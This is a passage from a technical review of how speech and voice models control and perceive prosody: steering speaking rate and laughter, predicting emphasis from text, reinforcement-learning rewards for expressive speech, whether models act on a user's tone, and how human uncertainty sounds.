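Speaking rate is easier to isolate than emotion because software can speed up or slow down a recording without changing its words, voice or pitch. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) made a slow and a fast copy of each of 500 recordings and ran all three versions through the backbones of Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and CosyVoice 2. The direction v̂ from the average slow state to the average fast state, scaled to length 1, should then reflect little besides rate. A direction computed from naturally slow and fast speech also worked, but the gap between the two classes was six times smaller.

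A state's position along this direction is

s(h) = (h − c) · v̂

where c is the average state at normal speed. Verdini and colleagues compared two ways of steering. The usual one adds the same amount at every step:

h′ = h + kΔv̂

The other, which they call clamping, moves the state to a fixed position:

h′ = h + (kΔ − s(h))v̂

Δ is half the distance between slow and fast speech, and k is the requested strength. If the target kΔ is 2, the first method always adds 2. Clamping adds 1.5 if the state is at 0.5, adds nothing if it is at 2, and subtracts 1 if it is at 3.

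The difference matters because the backbone receives its own earlier tokens as input. Once the speech is fast, the next state is already shifted toward fast speech, and a constant push makes the speech faster still. In one long sentence, Qwen3-TTS kept accelerating under the first method but settled at a steady rate with clamping. With a strong push toward slow speech, 92% of recordings never ended under the first method, while all of them ended with clamping. Clamping reduced the rate from 3.54 to 2.14 words per second and raised the word error rate only from 6.6% to 8.6%.

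Clamping sometimes does worse than the constant push. On a public test with 1,088 sentences and a target rate 25% faster than normal, clamping raised CosyVoice 2's word error rate from 2.4% to 17.6%, while the constant push raised it only to 4.2%. In a listening test on Qwen3-TTS, people preferred clamped speech in 48.2% of comparisons and a recording that software had stretched to the same rate in 40.8%.

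Verdini and colleagues' layer-by-layer search gives the most useful result for locating delivery. At each layer, they trained a probe to tell slow speech from fast, and separately measured how much clamping at that layer alone changed the rate. The probe was almost perfect at nearly every depth, but clamping did almost nothing in the early layers, had its largest effect around the middle and weakened toward the output. Probe accuracy therefore could not have been used to choose where to intervene. The problem is more severe here than in *CoCoEmo*, where the layers with the best emotion probes were only somewhat better places to steer.

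### Comparing the layers

| Study | System | What changed | Layer steered | Steering compared across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdini and colleagues | Qwen3-TTS | Rate | 14 of 28 | Yes |
| Verdini and colleagues | MOSS-TTS | Rate | 18 of 36 | Yes |
| Verdini and colleagues | CosyVoice 2 | Rate | 14 of 24 | Yes |
| Koriagin and colleagues | CosyVoice 3 | Laughter, rate, speaker's sex | 20 of 24 | No |
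| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | IndexTTS2 | Emotion | 16 | No |

Only the speaking-rate study supports a claim about which layers work best. The other two studies show that steering works at the layers they chose, but other layers might have worked as well or better. Wang and colleagues steered emotion at layers 14 and 17 of CosyVoice 2, so the middle of that backbone seems to be a good place to change both emotion and rate.

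The two results on rate are harder to reconcile. Verdini and colleagues found that their control weakened in layers closer to the output of CosyVoice 2, but Koriagin and colleagues changed the rate greatly at layer 20 of CosyVoice 3, whose backbone is the same size. The models differ in their training, and Koriagin and colleagues may have used a much stronger intervention. They used α = ±50, while Verdini and colleagues compared layers at k = ±2 on a different scale. A late layer that barely responds to a moderate intervention may still respond to an extreme one. Nobody has tested both methods on the same model.

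There is a little evidence from models that compose their own replies. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to particular emotions. In all three models tested, most of these neurons were in the middle-to-late layers of the language model. The same procedure also found neurons in the speech-synthesis module of Qwen2.5-Omni, but changing them had little effect. This fits the view that the language model sets the emotion and the later parts carry it out. However, changing the language model can also change the words it produces, so emotional wording may account for part of the effect. The number of neurons in each layer also doesn't show how strongly that layer affects the voice.

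### Forcing a laugh and deciding to laugh

Steering feature 14834 can make CosyVoice 3 laugh, but this doesn't show that the model uses that feature when it produces laughter without steering. Koriagin and colleagues chose features for steering partly by scoring steered audio samples, which favored features that can force an effect. They present a different feature, 233, as a detector of laughter.

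A feature that responds to a pattern in the input may have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that few features in Google's text model Gemma 2 both responded to an input pattern and pushed the output toward particular words. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Features that respond to the input were mostly in the first half of the network, and those that drive the output were mostly in the last third. Layer 20 of CosyVoice 3 is also in the last third of its own network. Steering worked two to three times better when Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output.

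The laughter probes in CosyVoice 3 gave a similar result. At layer 16, the best single feature separated recordings of laughter from neutral speech with an AUROC of 0.929. At layer 20, where the team steered the model, the best single feature reached only 0.695, although all the features together still separated the recordings perfectly. These scores only measure how well the features detect laughter in a recording that the model is given to imitate. The laughs and the neutral speech also came from different collections, so the probes may have picked up differences in recording quality.

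The label "laughter" also doesn't show whether a feature becomes active before a laugh and helps to cause it, or only responds to one already under way. The team collected the strongest examples while the backbone was processing human recordings, and each clip includes half a second on either side of the peak. A decision to laugh would have to show up before the first token of the laugh.

*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can request a laugh by putting a laughter marker in the text. To test feature 14834 directly, researchers could generate the same sentence with and without the marker and check whether the feature becomes active just before the laugh. They could then generate the marked sentence again while holding the feature at its value from the unmarked run. If the laugh disappeared, the feature would be part of what normally causes it. Koriagin and colleagues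 report no such test.

The study of emotion comes closer, because it also reduced the six features while IndexTTS2 was imitating an emotional recording. This brought angry speech to a similarity of 0.939 with neutral speech, compared with 0.841 when random features were reduced, so the six features probably do help to produce anger in ordinary use. For sadness, the scores were 0.941 and 0.939, which is no real difference. The test also isn't quite a removal, because subtracting a fixed amount can push a feature below zero, which never happens without intervention. And since the researchers selected the emotional recording, the features may only pass on its emotion rather than determine which emotion is expressed.

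### Is there a feature for doubt?

None of these studies reports a feature for doubt. The closest is feature 164 at layer 20 of CosyVoice 3, which Gemini labeled "Stutters, false starts, and hesitation markers". It is a mixed feature that responds to stutters in both the transcript and the sound. Its label had an unusually high test AUROC of 1.000, but Koriagin and colleagues did not steer the feature, so it is unknown whether doing so would make the voice hesitate.

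Only a dozen labeled examples from layer 20 are published, so a feature for an unsure tone could exist among the thousands not listed. CosyVoice 3's training may have done little to produce one, since the 100 most common speaking styles in its training data include "confident", "authoritative" and "conflicted", but not "hesitant" or "unsure".

The method that worked for speaking rate would also be hard to apply to doubt, because no software can make a recording sound less certain without changing anything else. Even a working hesitation feature in CosyVoice 3 would only show how the system reads hesitant text or imitates a hesitant speaker. To learn whether doubt about an answer activates such a feature, researchers would have to look for it in a speech-to-speech model and compare questions the model can and can't answer.

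## How wording and training shape the delivery

If a voice model says "I'm not certain" in a hesitant voice, it may only be saying those words the way people usually say them. Researchers need to know how much of the delivery follows from the wording before they can attribute the tone to the model's doubt.

### How much the words reveal

Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, used language models to predict the loudness, length and pitch of each word audiobook narrators spoke, and where they paused. The text predicted a large part of each, but not all of it.

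Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, asked what the unpredictable part is about. They measured how much a transcript and a recording each reveal about three features of a sentence: whether it is sarcastic, which of ten emotions it expresses, and whether it is a question. Their measure is mutual information:

MI(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the feature and X is the transcript or the recording. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand, and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing or hearing X. Half the sentences in the sarcasm data are sarcastic, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If reading the transcripts left 0.98 bits of uncertainty, the text would convey 0.02 bits about sarcasm.

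To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the team trained GPT-2-based classifiers on the transcripts and classifiers built from Whisper, a speech recogniser, on the recordings. Because a recording also contains the words, they subtracted the information in the text from the information in the audio and treated the difference as the contribution of prosody.

| Feature | Recordings | Information in audio compared with text | Added by prosody |
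|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Television comedies | More than 10 times as much | 0.20 bits |
| Emotion | Podcasts | More than 10 times as much | 0.46 bits |
| Question or not | Podcasts | 2.4 times as much | 0.38 bits |

For questions, by these figures, about 0.27 bits come from the text and 0.65 from the audio. English often marks a question by word order, as in "Are you coming?" But the team removed all punctuation, so recognizing "You're leaving already?" as a question depends on the melody.

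The classifiers saw one sentence at a time, without the preceding conversation that would often show whether "I really love this place!" was sincere or sarcastic. GPT-2 is also an old model, and a stronger one might extract more from the text, which would shrink the share credited to prosody. Still, a text-to-speech system given a single sentence has little basis for choosing between a sincere and a sarcastic reading.

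### Which words get the emphasis

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tests how well text predicts the emphasis on individual words. The data come from English audiobooks. Software had combined each word's pitch, loudness and duration into a score and classed the word as not emphasised, emphasised or strongly emphasised.

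| Method | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, asked without examples | Text | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, asked with 500 examples | Text | 62.0% |
| Each word's most common class in the training data | Text | 62.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3.8 27B's word embeddings | Text | 62.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3.8 27B's best layer | Text | 66.7% |
| Best text model | Text | 68.8% |
| Best speech model | Recording | 84.7% |

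Word identity accounted for most of what the text models could predict about emphasis. For example, function words such as "the" rarely get much emphasis. Embeddings ignore context, so the gain from 62.9% with embeddings to 66.7% with Qwen3.8's hidden states shows that the hidden states also contain information about emphasis that depends on context.

The model's answers revealed less of this information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared occurrences of the same word with different emphasis. The probe ranked the emphasised occurrence higher 69% of the time and the model's answers did so 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the question and recalibrating the answers did not close the gap. GPT-4o seemed to follow a rule of thumb, giving the strongest emphasis to the last word in 81% of the sentences, while the narrators did so in 32%.

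Larger models barely improved the predictions, partly because narrators differ. When two people read the same text, their words fell into the same class only 63.8% of the time. This agreement limits how well any text model could do. Suppose readers would leave a word unemphasised with probability 0.6, emphasise it with probability 0.3 and emphasise it strongly with probability 0.1. Two readers would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while a model that always guesses the most likely class would be right with probability 0.6. In general,

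agreement ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √agreement

For the audiobooks, this puts the best possible accuracy between 63.8% and 79.9%, if readers choose independently given the text. The best text model is within this range, so the text may still contain information the models don't use.

On a smaller set of passages with two readers each, one text model matched the first reader on 67.4% of the words and the second on 70.6%, more than the 64.2% on which the readers matched each other. The model seems to have learned something like what people's readings have in common. By contrast, a speech model matched the reader it heard on 80.3% of the words and the other reader on 65.8%.

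How predictable a word is also affects its emphasis. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is and equals −ln p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, its surprisal is 0.05 nats, and at 0.40 it is 0.92 nats. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis cite earlier work in which emphasis correlated with surprisal, but using surprisal improved synthetic speech only slightly. They didn't test surprisal in their own experiments.

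This correlation could be mistaken for a sign of doubt. A Talker that has learned to stress unexpected words could stress "Canberra" because the word is unexpected given the text alone, without any access to the Thinker's confidence. The extra stress also would not necessarily make the word sound hesitant.

### When the context moves the emphasis

The most common way to read a sentence aloud is sometimes wrong for the conversation. In "The manager booked the flight", the speaker should stress "manager" to correct a mistake about who made the booking, but "flight" to correct a mistake about what was booked. Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing What to Stress*, wrote 113 sentences, each with two contexts that call for different emphasis.

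Given the text, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right word to emphasize in both contexts for 76.1% of the sentences. The text-to-speech systems shifted the emphasis correctly for at most 3.5%, whether the context came before the sentence or in an instruction, and mostly used one default reading.

Model size may partly explain the gap. Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model, succeeded on only 5.3% of the sentences. CosyVoice 3, one of the speech systems tested, has a backbone of about that size in the version Koriagin and colleagues studied, so it may be unable to work out which word to stress.

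The speech systems also faced a harder test, because an automatic detector had to find the stress on the right word and not on the alternative. The detector agreed only moderately with listeners. Even when the researchers marked the word to stress, the two systems tested this way succeeded on only 10.6% and 11.5% of the sentences. Part of the failure must therefore come from poor control over stress, detector errors, or both. Similarly, Fish Audio S2 didn't raise its final pitch when Vigneaux and Cole added tags such as [questioning].

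### Writing prosody as tokens

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PROSODYLM*, built a speech model whose choices of pitch and timing are easier to inspect. ProsodyLM first writes the text of a sentence. It then goes through the sentence again and writes, for each word, the length of the pause before it, the word itself and five prosody tokens. They stand for

- the average duration of the word's speech sounds
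- the range of its pitch
- its median pitch
- the slope of its pitch
- its energy

Each token has one of 512 levels. "It's Paris." takes ten tokens plus the pauses, compared with 320 audio codes in CSM. A decoder adapted from the text-to-speech system StyleTTS 2 fills in the finer pitch and energy contours and produces the sound. The tokens leave out voice quality, so the language model cannot use them to specify a breathy or tense voice.

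The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, and trained it to predict the next token on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks. They didn't train it separately on emphasis or emotion. For comparison, they trained two similar models on the same recordings with ordinary speech tokens, one using codes from Mimi and the other using codes from the voice model GLM-4-Voice.

The ProsodyLM paper first tests whether the content of a passage changes its prosody. In one test, Tom says "Isabella pushed the chair forcefully", Jerry asks whether he said "dragged", and Tom repeats the sentence with "pushed". People usually raise their pitch on the corrected word and lower it on the words that follow, a pattern called contrastive focus. Across 40 such passages, ProsodyLM on average made both pitch changes. Few of the other systems did, and GPT-4o was the main exception.

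ProsodyLM also spoke about 5% more slowly when repeating the sentence, as people tend to do when they clarify. Most of the other systems sped up, including all three larger commercial or openly released ones. The model that used Mimi's codes slowed down too, so this behavior does not require prosody tokens.

These results look better than those of Turetzky and colleagues, but the tests differ. Qian and colleagues averaged pitch over many recordings, which can reveal a tendency too weak or irregular for a detector to find in each recording. Their passages also contain two strong cues, the misheard word and an explicit correction.

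Describing a character also affected the model's delivery, even when the description didn't mention the character's voice. The model spoke a quotation at a pitch about 22 Hz higher on average after a passage about a small, excited fox than after one about a slow-moving giant.

To test the opposite direction, from prosody to content, the researchers gave the model recordings of one sentence with the emphasis on different words. They followed each recording with the text "He emphasized" or "She emphasized" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each word. Stressing a word raised its log-probability by 0.066 on average, making it about 7% more likely (e^0.066 ≈ 1.07). For the two comparison models, the probability increased by less than 1%.

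In a similar test with emotional recordings, ProsodyLM gave a higher probability to the word for the emotion in the voice, most clearly for "sad" and "excited". Emphasis had a small effect, which Qian and colleagues measured as a change in probability because a sentence's content often suggests a different word from the one the speaker stressed. Prosody can therefore slightly influence what this model writes next, but the wording may still determine the answer.

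### Training on speech alone or with text

Many speech-to-speech models learn from interleaved data, in which some words of a recording appear as text and the others as speech tokens. This training changes how a model processes speech. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied a model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states to see which tokens those states made most likely. In a model based on Llama 3.2, these were speech tokens in the early layers, text tokens in the middle layers and speech tokens again in the last few.

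For 62% of the spoken words, the written form was among the top ten candidates at some layer, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. When the model was given the spoken phrase "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" also appeared. The effect nearly disappeared in models that had started without a pretrained text model or had trained without interleaving. Sternberg and colleagues did not establish that the model uses these hidden transcriptions, or whether working in text harms its handling of sound.

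An earlier comparison in *Optimizing Speech Language Models for Acoustic Consistency* (Rohanian and Krauthammer, 2025) suggests a drawback. It used two 1-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and audio codec, one trained on speech alone and the other on interleaved speech and text.

They tested both on SALMon, a benchmark by Maimon, Roth and Adi (2024). Each item pairs two recordings, and the model passes if it gives the more natural one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the consistency tests, the worse recording changes partway through, for example from one speaker to another. In the matching tests, the worse recording has an emotion or background noise that doesn't fit the words.

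| Test | Speech only | Interleaved | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent emotion | 81.8% | 73.0% | 97.2% |
| Consistent speaker | 90.0% | 83.5% | 91.5% |
| Consistent room acoustics | 91.0% | 84.5% | 94.4% |
| Emotion matches the words | 48.5% | 54.5% | 93.3% |
| Background matches the words | 51.5% | 58.0% | 95.8% |

Interleaving made the model less sensitive to sudden changes in the voice and somewhat better at relating sound to meaning. However, its score on one consistency test, for random changes of background noise, rose from 68.5% to 71.5%. The interleaved model was also better at telling real spoken words from invented ones, with 73.7% accuracy compared with 67.0%.

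The improvement in matching emotion to words is small, from chance to slightly above it. Rohanian and Krauthammer trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may come from random variation in training. The tests also measure which recordings the models assign higher probability to, not how the models' own speech sounds.

### Rewarding what is easy to score

Developers often refine a trained model with reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, a scoring system rates each one, and training makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely.

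Training a speech model with a reward that ignores prosody can flatten its delivery. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) describes a text-to-speech system trained with GRPO to produce speech that a recogniser could transcribe accurately. Its speech led to fewer transcription errors than any other version's, but its pitch varied less and listeners found it unnatural. Flat speech is easy to transcribe, and the reward did not penalise it. Adding a reward for resembling the target speaker made training unstable, and some recordings never ended.

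Later systems reward more than accuracy. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines scores for correct words, duration, varied output and natural prosody.

In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that when a model composes its own replies, a single reward for the whole reply mainly trains the text. They split the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's weights, into a part from the text tokens and a part from the speech tokens. The text part was much stronger, and the cosine similarity between the two was close to zero on average, so adjustments that improve the words do not consistently improve the sound. Automatic judges also agreed with people more closely about a reply's content than about its delivery.

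WavAlign therefore trains the two kinds of token differently:

loss = (1 − λ) · L(imitation, all tokens) + λ · L(GRPO, text tokens only)

The imitation term trains the model to reproduce example replies, which keeps the speech natural. The GRPO term uses the scores to improve the wording. Its weight, λ, grows when at least one sampled reply is good and the scores differ enough to be informative. Before it is averaged over time, λ is the product of 0.8, a factor for the best score and a factor for the variance, with both factors between 0 and 1. If four replies score 2, 2, 4 and 4 out of 5, the variance is 1. The maximum variance is 4, so the variance factor is 0.25. λ before averaging is then at most 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and imitation dominates.

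The team tried this on two existing models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio. The table shows their average scores for expressive speech, out of 5.

| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Imitation only | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| WavAlign | 2.91 | 2.90 |

WavAlign also raised the average score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 55.0 to 57.6 for VITA-Audio and from 69.1 to 70.8 for Kimi-Audio. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training rewards and the expressiveness scores, so the models may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. However, people who compared VITA-Audio before and after the training found the new version more natural in 66% of cases and the old one in 20%.

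A more expressive voice is not necessarily a better guide to whether an answer is reliable. Chen and colleagues had people rate delivery to check the automatic judges, and told these raters to ignore whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer could therefore get the top rating if the voice was clear, warm and fluent.

### A fitting voice without doubt behind it

ProsodyLM's training data came from audiobook narrators reading from a script. A narrator can make "I'm not sure it was Tuesday" sound doubtful without feeling any doubt. A model trained on such recordings can learn which tone usually goes with those words and produce it whether or not the model is uncertain.

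The same habit could give "It's Canberra" the firm, falling intonation of a plain statement however uncertain the Thinker was, and give hedging words a hesitant tone. The steering experiments on emotion showed that a voice doesn't have to follow the wording. But a model that had only learned how people usually read such words would also match its voice to them, so a good match is no evidence that any other internal state affected the sound.

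## Whether a tone of voice the model hears changes its response

A voice model's hidden states could encode uncertainty about an answer while its voice still sounds as assured as usual. Researchers can study this kind of gap by giving a model the same sentence in a calm and a frightened voice, then checking whether its hidden states differ and whether its response does. If models often represent a tone without acting on it, signs of uncertainty in a model's hidden states would be weak evidence that its voice expresses that uncertainty.

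### Naming the tone of a recording

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four models that take speech as input and answer in text. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, can also speak, but they examined only its text answers. They had the models classify recordings as questions or statements, or as one of four emotions, and matched the recordings by speaker and wording so that only prosody distinguished the categories.

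A wrong answer can have three causes. The audio encoder, which converts the recording into vectors for the language model, may lose the tone. The language model may receive the tone but represent it as the wrong category. Or it may represent the right category but not use it in the answer.

Peng and Nuchged tested the encoders by training linear probes on the vectors that reach the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, the probes identified the tone 69% to 92% of the time, much more often than with untrained encoders. Phi-4-multimodal's encoder preserved the difference between questions and statements but lost much of the emotion.

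To see which category the language model represents, the researchers applied its output layer to the hidden state just before the answer and compared the scores of words such as "question" and "statement". They tested four models on three collections of recordings, but excluded one of the twelve combinations because DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on those recordings. In eight of the other eleven, the correct category could be read from the late layers this way, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 1.00.

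The last test measures how much of this information appears in the answers. Peng and Nuchged gave each model the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a written note of the tone, and calculated

share recovered = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

Each term is the share of a category that the model labels correctly. If a model recognises 20% of the questions from the transcript, 50% from the recording and 95% with the note, it recovers 30 of the 75 percentage points that the note adds, or 40%.

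| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% (category not readable) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% (category not readable) | 16% (category not readable) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Excluded | 59% |

In seven of the eight readable cases, the model's answers fell well short of those it gave with a written note. In the clearest example, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording, even though a linear probe could perfectly separate questions from statements in its hidden states.

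The other cases are less clear-cut. A written note gives the answer explicitly, while a voice only suggests it, and Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that a model that gives words more weight than prosody would show the same pattern. The signal for questions was also fairly weak in the other three models, where a linear probe recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of 1. Even a model that used all of that signal would make many errors.

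Peng and Nuchged then showed that the hidden state influences the answer by changing it at the layer where the category was most readable. When they added a difference-of-means vector, for instance from neutral to angry, the answers shifted in the intended direction in all 18 combinations of model and tone pair. Interchange interventions, which copied the state from a matching recording with the opposite tone, also worked. Changing only 33 to 102 features of a sparse autoencoder worked in 17 of the 18 combinations.

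However, Peng and Nuchged describe the effect of the interventions as a bias toward one answer, not a selective recovery of the right one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D recordings that the model labeled angry rose from 36.6% to 100%, but a model that labeled every recording angry would also score 100%. Strong interventions also changed the model's answer for some recordings of the opposite category.

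### Acting on a hesitant voice

These models had to name a tone on request, but an assistant in conversation has to notice the tone without being asked and decide what to do about it. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 simulated service conversations. A user might ask for a cheap flight, for example, but have three other needs they don't mention at first. The assistant can ask questions, recommend one of 11 options or confirm a choice, and it succeeds if it ends with the option that fits best.

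Each scenario has two versions. For example, after the assistant recommends a night flight, the user in one version replies, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. The hesitation gives the assistant a reason to ask another question, though it doesn't reveal the preference. The table shows average success rates for two models that accept audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio.

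| Information about the user's replies | Need stated in words | Need signaled only by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 52.3% | 14.3% |
| Recording | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Transcript and recording | 49.8% | 15.1% |
| Transcript and emotion label from a separate classifier | 50.8% | 32.5% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of the recording | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct judgment | 50.0% | 40.5% |

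When only the voice signaled the problem, adding the recording to the transcript barely helped the models. But Qwen2.5-Omni could detect the hesitation in a separate test, where it correctly judged whether the recommendation had left something unresolved for 85% of the recordings, compared with 92% for people. When the models first wrote down this judgment and then used it to choose their next action, they succeeded almost as often as when they were given the correct judgment.

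The extra step, which makes the model consider whether the user is satisfied, may have helped for reasons unrelated to the voice. Liu and colleagues did not test it with only the transcript, but their experiment with five text models suggests that prompting a model about satisfaction can help by itself. On 48 scenarios, a label that always read "unresolved" raised success from 34.8% to 53.3%, and correct labels raised it to 68.1%. More than half of the gain could thus be achieved with a label that contained no information about the user's tone.

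### Crying, frightened and sarcastic callers

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, June 2026) reported a similar gap in four commercial systems: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5-Omni Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni Flash. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back a person who insisted, either calmly or while crying, that everything was fine. In another, it played a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer with a calm or frightened customer. In the third, it recruited a volunteer who agreed either sincerely or sarcastically.

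All four systems ended the call with the crying person and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer in all five runs of each condition. They also approved 19 of the 20 transfers by the frightened customer. Yet three of the four could usually identify the tone when the researchers asked directly. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus recognised the distress, fear and sarcasm in all 20 trials of each and never reported them in the neutral versions. The Flash version had trouble hearing the difference, and called both the frightened and the calm customer frightened every time.

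The prompts may explain some of the behavior. The dispatcher's instructions described the call as short and routine, which could encourage a system to hang up. But the recruiter's system was instructed to check whether the caller's agreement matched their actual willingness, and this didn't stop any system from enrolling the sarcastic caller. The researchers used one synthetic opening recording for each tone in a scenario, so the exact rates might differ with other voices.

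A stronger instruction, to listen to the tone and not act on the words alone, had uneven effects. With it, Gemini escalated all five of the frightened customer's transfers, and GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus escalated four each. But only one of the 20 calls with the crying person stayed open, although the systems mentioned the person's distress more often. A milder instruction, to pay attention to the tone, made GPT Realtime 2 more cautious whether or not the customer sounded frightened. It escalated three of five transfers for both the frightened customer and the calm one.

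Training can make a model respond to tone more reliably. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers. On a safety test with cues such as a child's voice or a fearful tone, the model adapted its response in 14.6% of cases, and in 29.0% with a reminder to heed such cues. They then trained the model without the reminder to match the next-word probabilities it produced with the reminder. This raised the rate to 40.3%, while accuracy on a separate test of recognizing vocal cues stayed at 53%, so the model had learned to use the cues without getting better at recognizing them.

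The default training examples involved only children's voices, either asking the question or audible in the background, yet the model's score on emotional speech rose from 0% to 55.6%. Learning to use one vocal cue seems to have helped the model use another.

### New words or a new voice

A reply can suit the user's tone through its words, its delivery or both. *TASTE2* (2026), a report on a conversational voice model, distinguishes the two but leaves to future work the task of adapting without explicit instructions. Most other evidence on speech-to-speech models does not separate words from delivery.

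Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, gave models sentences such as "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", spoken in a happy or angry voice. They scored the content and style of each spoken reply together on a five-point scale. A cascade that ignored the user's tone scored 3.18, close to Qwen2.5-Omni's 3.37 and GPT-4o's 3.40. Fine-tuning on example replies raised Kimi-Audio's score from 2.35 to 3.96, and then adding reinforcement learning raised it to 4.38, so speech-to-speech models can learn to respond much more appropriately.

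It is unclear how much of that improvement is in the voice. When Yang and colleagues checked their automatic judge against people's ratings, the correlation was 0.776 when the judge had a description of the reply's tone and 0.757 when it had no information about how the reply sounded, so the score seems to depend mostly on the words.

Hearing the user does not consistently improve the reply either. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice-technology company Hume AI, people rated how well 15 systems interpreted ambiguous tones when given either the recording or only its transcript. In nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with the recording and ten did worse. In ten scripted scenarios, ten did better with the recording and five did worse. The direction of the difference reversed between the two sets for nine systems, so a benefit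 found with one set of recordings may not hold for another.

*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rated the wording and voice of models' responses separately. The researchers wrote 1,137 neutral sentences and presented each in different vocal styles. GPT-4o scored 3.42 out of 5 for taking the user's vocal cues into account in its wording and 3.34 for matching them in its own voice. Adding a written description of the cue raised these scores to 4.45 and 4.42. It also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's scores, from 2.92 to 3.68 for wording and from 3.24 to 3.75 for voice. These models can therefore adapt their delivery more than they do from the recording alone, much as the Hear2Act models acted on hesitation once they had a written note of it.

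The voice scores are uncertain because Gemini supplied them and people often disagreed with it. On a sample of replies, Gemini gave GPT-4o's voice 3.34 and Step-Audio's 3.35, while people gave them 2.49 and 4.15. The human raters attributed GPT-4o's low score partly to its formal vocal timbre.

Acoustic measurements avoid this problem. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) correlated the intensity of the emotion that each reply should suit with the reply's average pitch. In six existing models, the rank correlation was only 0.03 to 0.18. Fine-tuning one of them, GLM-4-Voice, on 18,000 synthetic exchanges in which a text-to-speech system had spoken the replies in a suitable style raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.40.

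The fine-tuned model also varied its wording more between emotions, with a similarity of 0.223 between replies, compared with 0.459 for the original GLM-4-Voice. Some of the change in pitch may therefore come from reading livelier or gentler sentences aloud. The model can also receive the user's emotion as two numbers in its prompt, so the higher correlation is not necessarily a response to the user's voice.

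Moshi's replies are harder to interpret. Kuli let Moshi answer 250 recordings, 50 for each of five emotions, without steering. The emotion classifier gave the replies an average probability of 0.505 for neutral, 0.234 for happy and 0.001 for angry. Moshi evidently did not answer angry users angrily, which would rarely be appropriate. The averages combine replies to all five emotions, so they do not show whether Moshi spoke differently to a sad user than to a happy one.

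In all these comparisons, the models also generated the wording of their replies. To isolate delivery, researchers would have to keep the reply's wording fixed and change only the tone of the user's voice. Kuli's technique of making Moshi speak given sentences could be adapted for this. In Qwen3-Omni, a change in delivery would not prove that the Thinker had set the tone, because the Talker receives audio features of the user's speech, which might affect its delivery directly.

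## How doubt sounds and how listeners respond to it

Researchers need to know what doubt sounds like before they can test whether a model's doubt affects its voice. The obvious reference is how people sound when they answer questions they aren't sure about. Researchers also need to know how listeners respond, because a hesitant tone can warn someone about a wrong answer only if that person notices it and takes it as doubt.

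### Answering without being sure

Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, filmed 20 adults answering 40 factual questions, such as what the capital of Switzerland is. The adults then went through the questions again and rated their "feeling of knowing", which is how sure they were that they would recognise each correct answer in a multiple-choice test. They took that test at the end. When adults were unsure, they were more likely to answer late, say "uh" or "um", use a high intonation, move their eyebrows and make a funny face.

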